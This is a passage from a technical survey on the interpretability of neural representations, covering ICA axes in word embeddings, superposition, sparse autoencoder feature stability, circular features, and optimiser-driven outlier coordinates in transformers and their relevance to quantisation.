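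Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained a 512-dimensional word2vec embedding and had people test both ends of every axis. Annotators saw the four most extreme words at one end, mixed with an intruder, and had to pick the intruder. They succeeded for 42% of the ends with ICA and 31% with the original units, while guessing would give 20%. Most ICA axes seemed to have a meaning at one end only. If so, even annotators who found every intruder at the meaningful ends would score only about 60% overall, counting lucky guesses at the other ends. GPT-3.5, an older language model, took a similar test and found the intruder for 46% of the ends with ICA, 28% with the original units and 27% with PCA, so PCA did not improve on the original units.

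Musil and Mareček also combined axes. When they multiplied each word's score on a "sound" axis by its score on an "animals" axis, "growl", "barking" and "purr" ranked highest. Other axes, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David, reflected quirks of the news text used for training.

### Agreement between languages and models

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings of seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese, and used word translations to match the axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals appeared in all seven. PCA axes matched much less closely. English word axes also matched axes from the language model BERT and from several image models. On BERT's sea axis, "shore" scored high when it meant land by the water and near zero in the phrase "shore up".

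A translation test suggests a weaker conclusion than their claim that the axes are nearly universal. The table gives the percentage of English words whose first suggested translation was correct, averaged over five languages. For the last column, they first rotated and rescaled every embedding at random.

| How the embeddings were aligned | Original embeddings | After random changes |
|---|---|---|
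| Any linear map, fitted to known translations | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation, fitted to known translations | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA on each language separately | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA on each language separately | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA did far better than PCA, but its axes carried over only part of what the fitted maps carried over. The random changes hardly affected ICA. Word2vec's objective allows any invertible linear map of the embeddings, and whitening followed by ICA should give the same axes after any such map, apart from order and sign, as long as the words and their weights stay the same. An ICA axis is therefore better defined than a unit under the standard that Yao and colleagues set for claims about representations.

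### ICA in newer models

Two follow-ups put ICA axes to practical use. *SCDTour* (2025) sorts and merges the axes to explain how words have changed in meaning. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) labels axes of modern text embeddings with the words that score highest and lowest on them.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) extended the method to the internal vectors of the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Standard ICA software often fails to converge on such vectors. With a million vectors per layer, it converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling each vector to length one and tolerating a few unstable axes raised this to 10 layers.

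An expert then examined 50 randomly chosen axes from each model and labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second expert wrote new sentences to test each of these labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. On one axis, labelled "after", that word scored −22.4 in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but replacing it with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The audit covered only ICA axes, so it does not show how many random directions the expert would have labelled. The most non-Gaussian axes also tended to respond to single words or short phrases, which are the easiest patterns to label.

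Liu and Han also looked at the input embeddings of "king" and "queen" in Qwen. Both words scored high on a "royal" axis. "Queen" also scored high on a "woman, female" axis and on one for the letter Q, while one of the strongest axes for "king" was for the letter K. The offset between the two words therefore mixes gender with spelling, which is another reason to average over several pairs.

### Changing the vectors instead of the axes

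A pure rotation such as DensRay's loses no information and preserves the angles between vectors. ICA also whitens the vectors, which is reversible but changes those angles. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' analogy test, whitening lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.54 when all 300 coordinates were used. Researchers can avoid this drop by applying ICA's rotation to the unwhitened vectors, but the resulting coordinates are no longer meant to be independent.

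Other methods produce new vectors. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) introduces BiImp, which retrains word2vec with an extra term in its objective. BiImp assigns one concept to the positive end of each axis and another to the negative end, and the extra term pushes the words for each concept towards that concept's end. With 300 axes, it can represent 600 concepts.

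An axis's score depends on how many words from a single category appear among its most extreme words. The categories come from a separate list. Averaged over all axes, the positive ends scored 12.8 for ordinary word2vec, 18.6 after a rotation closely related to varimax, and 36.2 to 52.9 for BiImp, depending on the strength of the extra term. A weak term reduced accuracy on analogies only slightly. In a version that also had a gender axis, raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on grammatical analogies from 67% to 46%.

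*SPINE* (2017) re-encodes already trained vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns each vector into a longer one with only a few nonzero values. According to *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023), its training balances reconstructing the original vector against keeping most of the new values at zero. The new dimensions are easier to read. For "mint", one of the strongest has "onion", "basil", "yogurt" and "coriander" as its top words, whereas word2vec's strongest has "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy". But the re-encoding loses information. On one collection of English text, SPINE's correlation with human similarity ratings was lower than word2vec's on two of three tests, for example 0.65 against 0.72.

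These methods can be more useful than a rotation to someone who needs readable vectors, but they are weaker evidence about the original embedding. For example, BiImp's axes have meanings because the researchers assigned those meanings.

### Testing whether the axes are real

An analyst who tries enough rotations may find a theme in anything. The analyst chooses what to look for, but whether the embedding contains it is a factual question, and the simplest way to test it is with new words. DensRay's axes, for example, were used to rank words that had not been used to fit them. ICA uses no labels, but people name its axes after seeing the top words, so the names also need testing on new examples, as in Liu and Han's audit.

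Agreement between runs can rule out chance effects only from what varied between them. Musil and Mareček ran ICA twice on the same embedding, and a large share of the axes from one run each closely matched a single axis from the other. These matches are not an accident of ICA's random starting point, but they could still be an accident of the embedding's training. The comparison across languages is stronger evidence because each embedding was trained separately on different text. Guillot and colleagues trained SPINE ten times and found similar test scores, but runs with similar scores may have learned different dimensions.

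Random rotations provide a baseline for how often people see a theme in an axis that has none. But they are too easy a comparison for ICA, because ICA searches many directions and keeps the most unusual. With too few words, this search finds non-Gaussian directions even in pure noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely for their seven languages, whose embeddings each have 300 dimensions and 50,000 words. A stricter test would run ICA on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, or DensRay on shuffled labels, and check whether the resulting axes look as good as the real ones.

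## Codes with more features than dimensions

Rotating a 300-dimensional embedding produces 300 axes, so at most 300 features can each have their own axis. ICA has the same limit. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Each feature can still have a readable direction, but the readings are reliable only when few features are active at once.

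### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network with two units represents three topics by directions of length one, at 120 degrees to one another:

cooking = (1, 0), sailing = (−0.5, 0.87), tennis = (−0.5, −0.87)

The vector for a text is the sum of the directions of its topics. No two of the three topic directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can align at most one of them with an axis. Stretching the space as well could align two, but the third would still be a mixture of both axes, because it always equals minus the sum of the other two.

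The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5. This gives the following projections:

| Active topics | Vector | Cooking | Sailing | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking and sailing | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cooking, with sailing at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one topic active, setting the negative readings to zero recovers the topic exactly. With two, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. A cut-off at 0.25 still identifies both if topics are only ever present or absent. If they vary in strength, a weak topic can vanish, as sailing does in the third row. With all three active, the vector is zero, the same as for a text with no topic, so no method of reading can tell the two apart.

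*Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If the directions are random, k other active features typically change a reading by about √(k/n) in a space of n dimensions, so the same number of active features interferes less in a larger space. In 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features cause an error of about 0.1, which a cut-off can remove, but a thousand cause an error of about 1, as large as the reading itself.

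Superposition also makes units polysemantic. In the example, unit 1 has the value 1 for cooking and −0.5 for both sailing and tennis. No rotation can fix this, because if there are more features than units and every feature affects at least one unit, some unit must respond to more than one feature. Units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the rotated four-word code.

### The toy models of 2022

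*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce such codes. The researchers used artificial inputs, so they knew the features in advance. Each input x lists the values of n features. A value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a vector h of only m numbers and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

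ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. Training minimises

sum of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU step represented only as many features as it had dimensions, keeping the most important ones, at every sparsity.

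The three-topic example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each topic is present with probability p, independently of the others. After the ReLU step, the triangle's total squared error is 0 on texts with one topic, 0.5 on texts with two, and 3 on texts with all three, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Another network could give cooking and sailing one unit each and always guess the average value for tennis, for an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle does better whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.004, against 0.048 for the other network.

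The paper describes a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the error caused by interference. When only one topic is present, ReLU prevents this error by setting negative readings, such as the −0.5 here, to zero.

The researchers also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets. If Wᵢ is a feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, the share is

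Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / sum of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all features j

For each topic in the triangle, this share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity levels. BiImp builds this arrangement into word embeddings.

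Features that often occurred together had perpendicular directions where possible, and features that never occurred together tended to have opposite ones. Because the groupings are not random, a polysemantic unit could respond to the same mixture of features in several networks. Finding a unit with the same responses in several networks therefore does not prove that it represents a single feature.

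The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their model. The experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but not how common it is in language models, where nobody knows the true list of features.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading a code in superposition requires an overcomplete list of directions, meaning one with more directions than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind SPINE, learns such a list. For a vector v, it computes m activations f₁ to fₘ, then uses them as weights to rebuild the vector from m directions d₁ to dₘ:

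f = ReLU(Ev + c)

v̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts the directions, the matrix E and the constants b and c to minimise, on average over many vectors,

|v − v̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the penalty on activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a latent. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each vector.

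The penalty makes the choice of directions less arbitrary. Without it, one could multiply the latents by any invertible matrix and the directions by its inverse, and the reconstruction would stay the same. Yao and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty reduces this freedom to reordering latents and flipping signs. Non-Gaussian distributions play the same role in ICA. But this argument only rules out mixing within one solution, and quite different lists of directions may score equally well.

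Even the best-scoring list may not contain the true features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together. The penalty can also favour adding a direction for a combination of features. In the three-topic code, the vector for cooking and sailing has length one. Rebuilding it from the two topics takes two activations of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A fourth direction for "cooking and sailing" would halve that penalty, although it adds no new topic.

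*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn the semi-local code, with six latents. A larger one might learn the local code, with nine latents such as "blue square", because that code needs only one active latent at a time.

### Whether the list is unique

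If autoencoders recover the features of a network, two of them trained on the same vectors should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

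Autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while those with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had explanations that predicted well when they would be active, so a latent can have a clear meaning and still not reappear in another autoencoder. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with more latents.

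Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 Small. In an autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768 latents, including a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding those 657 latents to the smaller autoencoder cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so its original set of latents was incomplete.

The larger lists contained combinations too. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, and it split an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is rough. Still, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20%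 for guessing.

In the same study, 94% of latents had a close match in another autoencoder of the same size. The test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. It compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match. The type of autoencoder also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders, the type Leask and colleagues used on GPT-2, than between TopK autoencoders.

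Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They estimated how often each latent reappears, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, when training starts from new random weights. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows results for autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

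| Type | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Unstable latents also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Longer training reduced their share only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

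The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but the directions they found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because many different sets of directions can cover the same plane.

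The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million vectors. With a variant of TopK, only 2% of latents matched the reference after training on 5 million vectors, and 29% did after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference's. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

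Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the feature lists from full and reduced data converge as the data grow, if four conditions hold. Both runs must use the same objective, the average loss on the sample must approach its true value, training must come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The theorem cannot settle the dispute over whether the set of features is unique, because the last condition assumes that it is.

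Reproducibility distinguishes real structure from chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents largely disappeared, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. They also built a new autoencoder from the most stable latents of several runs, and after brief training it reconstructed the vectors about as well as an ordinary one. But a stable latent may still be a combination like "Einstein", because the penalty favors the same combinations in every run.

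### Features that need a plane

Some features have no single direction, so a longer list of directions does not help with them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an ideal version, Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is about 51 degrees further round. Projected onto the first axis, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. This axis separates Monday from the other days but not Tuesday from Sunday. Other lines can separate all seven days, but they also flatten the circle, so the days do not fall in weekly order along them.

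An offset cannot represent "the next day" either. As with opposites, the offset would have to be zero, because adding it seven times would have to lead back to the starting day. Rotating the plane by about 51 degrees takes each day to the next.

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude can form a reducible feature, because each can vary independently of the other. The two coordinates of an ideal circle depend on each other however the circle is rotated. To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined each group. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century.

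The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. They then edited the vector for the starting day, moving its point on the circle to another day and replacing everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with that of the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

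Circles may also explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on a circle with at most two active at a time, and if the points are evenly spread, rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good set. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make this argument for curved features in general in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They found that in practice autoencoders often divide a curve among many latents, each responding to part of it. Someone who examines one latent at a time can then miss the curve.

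Such a code is still interpretable, but the label applies to a plane instead of a line. Two projections locate a point in the plane, and its angle gives the day. Engels and colleagues regard the feature as linear because it occupies a fixed, low-dimensional part of the space. They propose that a network's vector is a sum of many such parts, which are nearly perpendicular to one another and most of which are inactive at any moment. Invertible linear maps preserve the number of dimensions, so the days still lie in a plane after such a map, although the circle may become an ellipse.

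A plane can be readable without every point in it having a meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle encodes time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the weekday vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the plane shifted it by one to two hours.

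Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, their vectors mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre, rather than falling between the two. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, but caution that the link between regions of stable output and meaningful states needs more study. Days are already a discrete concept, and the researchers have not yet run the same tests on continuous concepts such as colour.

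## What makes some axes special: activation functions and optimisers

Word2vec's training objective gives every rotation of an embedding the same score, but a network's architecture or training procedure can treat some axes differently from other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Activation functions create privileged bases inside a network's layers. In the vectors that transformers pass between layers, the main cause seems to be the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

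### Functions that act on each unit separately

A typical hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each number separately. Unlike the multiplication, ReLU has preferred axes. We can show this with the vector (1, −1), which represented "woman" in the four-word code, and the earlier rotation Q, which replaces (x, y) with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

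| Order of steps | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |

The two results even have different lengths, 1 and about 1.41. Without ReLU, one could rotate a layer's output and let the next layer undo the rotation. ReLU prevents this because it sets negative values to zero along one particular set of axes before the next layer can undo the rotation. The changes that remain harmless, such as reordering the units or doubling a unit's value and halving the strength of its outgoing connections, keep each unit on its own axis.

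Word2vec applies no activation function to its vectors, and a transformer applies none to its residual stream, the vector that it carries from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result through another. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that changing the stream's coordinates and adjusting these matrices to match therefore leaves the model's function unchanged. In theory, the stream has no privileged basis, although the hidden units inside the layers do.

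### Moving the favoured axes

If activation functions make representations line up with the native axes, a function that favours other directions should make them line up with those directions instead. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested this on small networks that compress and reconstruct images. Bird applied tanh, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1, along chosen directions instead of the native axes. In one network, the compressed vector had 24 numbers and tanh acted along 48 directions.

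To find out where the compressed vectors pointed, Bird rotated a test direction through the plane containing two favoured directions. At each angle, Bird measured the share of vectors within about 26 degrees of the test direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). If vectors cluster around the favoured directions, this share rises whenever the test direction passes one.

The count showed this pattern after training but not before. In a network with 10 units and 20 favoured directions, the same test found almost no alignment with the native axes or random directions. The alignment therefore depended on the activation function rather than the units.

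Bird excluded the other likely causes. The networks had no normalisation, their random starting weights favoured no direction, and Bird trained them with gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. No activation function came before the vectors that Bird measured, so tanh could not have squeezed them into place directly, and the network had to learn to put them there.

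The alignment was uneven, however. In some planes, most vectors clustered around the favoured directions, and in many others almost none did. With one arrangement of directions, the vectors consistently pointed the opposite way. The experiments used small image networks, so they do not show how strong the effect is in a language model.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reached values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because no activation function acts directly on the residual stream, so its coordinates should all look alike. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates went above 6 or below −6 at least once in a test on about 131,000 tokens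 (words or pieces of words). If the axes were arbitrary, even a large feature would add only about 3% of its size to each coordinate.

As a more general test, Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis across all the coordinates of a single token's vector, whereas ICA measures the kurtosis of one axis across many words. The entries of a randomly chosen direction look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, as do those of a sum of many such directions, so their kurtosis should be 3. A single outlier can raise it a lot. For example, adding one entry of 20 to 1,279 Gaussian entries with variance 1 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

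The transformer's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3. When the researchers randomly rotated the vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3. A high kurtosis indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. If the features have Gaussian values, for instance, the kurtosis can be 3 in a privileged basis too.

They then looked for the cause. One candidate was layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it. The standard version subtracts the average of all coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both operations depend on the axes. The researchers replaced it with

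xᵢ → α xᵢ / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate and α is one learned number for the whole vector. A rotation does not change RMS(x), so this version has no preferred axes. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another candidate was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so it might help to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the residual stream of a trained model and adjusted its matrices to match, its prediction error barely changed.

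To test whether rounding mattered during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, while the other used a separate rotation for each read from or write to the residual stream. Both learned as well as the ordinary model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers work in |
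|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same, since the coordinates are the same |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The outliers thus appeared in the coordinates used to store the layers' weights, and became large only if all layers shared those coordinates. A transformer can learn well without the outliers, which is evidence against the rounding explanation. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the probable cause because it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes, but they did not claim proof.

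### Why Adam depends on the axes

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which lists how much the error would change with each weight. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by

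−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant. Weights with small gradients therefore take almost as large a step as weights with large ones. On its first step, Adam in effect replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 0). Ignoring the minus sign in both updates, gradient descent moves along (5, 0) and Adam moves along (1, 0). In coordinates rotated by Q, the gradient for the same weights becomes (3, 4). Gradient descent then moves along (3, 4), which is still (5, 0) in the original coordinates. Adam moves along (1, 1), which is (1.4, −0.2) in the original coordinates, so its direction depends on the choice of coordinates.

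In 2024, two researchers compared the optimisers directly by training a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with a form of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and is also unaffected by rotation. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. However, gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, which would take too much compute for a large model.

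Adam may be fast partly because it depends on the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam did worse after a random rotation of all of a network's weights, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found the same for a small GPT-2. However, rotating only the weights that lead into each output unit did not make Adam significantly worse. Elhage and colleagues' rotations also mixed relatively few weights at a time, which may be why their models trained normally. If so, Adam could benefit from the axes of the weights as a whole without depending on the axes of the residual stream.

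### Why the outliers grow

The dependence on axes explains why outliers can line up with units, but not why they become so large. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, offer a partial explanation. They first compute each unit's root-mean-square value over many inputs and then take the kurtosis K of these values across units. K is 1 if all units are equally active and equals the number of units if a single one dominates. For n input vectors x with d coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared coordinate is 1, they show that

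n²d K + sum of (uᵢ · uⱼ)² over different units i and j = sum of (xₐ · x_b)² over all inputs a and b

Here uᵢ lists the values of unit i on all inputs. The right side depends only on dot products between the vectors, so rotating them cannot change it. A rotation can only shift the total on the left between the first term, which measures outliers, and the second, which measures correlations among units.

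For example, suppose two inputs both have the vector (√2, 0). Then K is 2, and the left side is 16 + 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), so K falls to 1 and the left side becomes 8 + 8.

If a network represents different inputs by similar vectors, the right side of the equation is large, so either the outliers or the correlations must be large too. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar vectors. The equation does not determine which term grows. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam is poor at creating correlations among units, so the excess goes into outliers.

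Normalisation also contributes. He and colleagues removed it from a transformer, added other measures to keep training stable, and compared several optimisers on models with 125 million parameters. AdamW, a common version of Adam, adjusts less to each weight when ε is larger. SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. The table shows K averaged over the layers.

| Optimiser | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
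|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| AdamW with larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 1.2 |

This is consistent with the 2023 result, in which Elhage and colleagues kept normalisation in the model but made it treat all axes alike, and the outliers remained. Normalisation of this kind cannot select an axis, but it can apparently help an outlier grow on an axis the optimiser already favours. For this reason, He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers in language models to the combination of normalisation and Adam.

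### Optimisers that respect rotation

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam scales the update to each weight separately. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ stretches the space along its axes by amounts called singular values. As *Musec* (2026) describes it, Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix G and sets its nonzero singular values to one, so the step has direction UVᵀ. Rotating G to QG changes U to QU, so the step becomes QUVᵀ, which is the original step rotated by Q. *Muon-C* (2026) makes this point for rotations of rows and columns in general.

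Outliers might therefore disappear with Muon. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They tried Muon both with and without Adam for the word embeddings, since people who use Muon often keep Adam for those.

| Training | Excess kurtosis |
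|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam almost everywhere barely helped, and even replacing it everywhere left large outliers. *S2D* (2026) also reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon. Park, Lee and colleagues eliminated the outliers only when they made two changes in addition to replacing Adam. They gave each normalisation step one scale factor for the whole vector, and they inserted trainable matrices next to the embeddings, which can spread an outlier over many coordinates. With only one of these two changes, the excess kurtosis was still 67 or 703, depending on the change.

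The result also limits what one can conclude from the 2023 test of normalisation. If several parts of a network can each produce outliers, removing one while keeping Adam may show no improvement, even though that part matters once Adam is gone. Similarly, the table includes no Adam-trained model with the two architectural changes, so it shows that combining them with Muon works but not how much Muon contributes.

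A model without outliers need not perform worse. The version with all three changes averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model. A longer run on one trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead modifies Adam itself, and the resulting variant, OrthoAdam, nearly eliminated outliers.

### Rotating a finished model

Much of this research aims to make quantisation easier. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these must cover the range from −20 to 20 in equal steps, each step is about 2.7, and most entries of ordinary size keep little more than their sign. One outlier can therefore make all the other coordinates much less precise.

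*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rotating a model after training, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their rounding test. The rotation spreads each outlier over many coordinates and leaves the output unchanged, apart from rounding. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks presented without examples.

Park, Lee and colleagues tried QuaRot on their own models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave their Adam-trained model a perplexity of over 14,000, and QuaRot reduced this to 16.6. For the model without outliers, perplexity was 45.9 with simple rounding and 14.4 with QuaRot. Rotation does not solve the problem completely, since *OffQ* (2026) finds that rotated vectors still vary too much for reliable 4-bit storage.

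As with word embeddings, a label that fits one coordinate of the residual stream no longer fits that coordinate after the rotation, even though the rotated model gives the same answers as the original.

### Privileged axes without a readable meaning

An axis can be privileged without representing anything a person would recognise. The outlier coordinates are an example. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that they differ from other coordinates mainly because their average is far from zero, not because they vary more. A unit that stays close to 20 for almost every word is easy to notice but carries little information about which word the network is processing.

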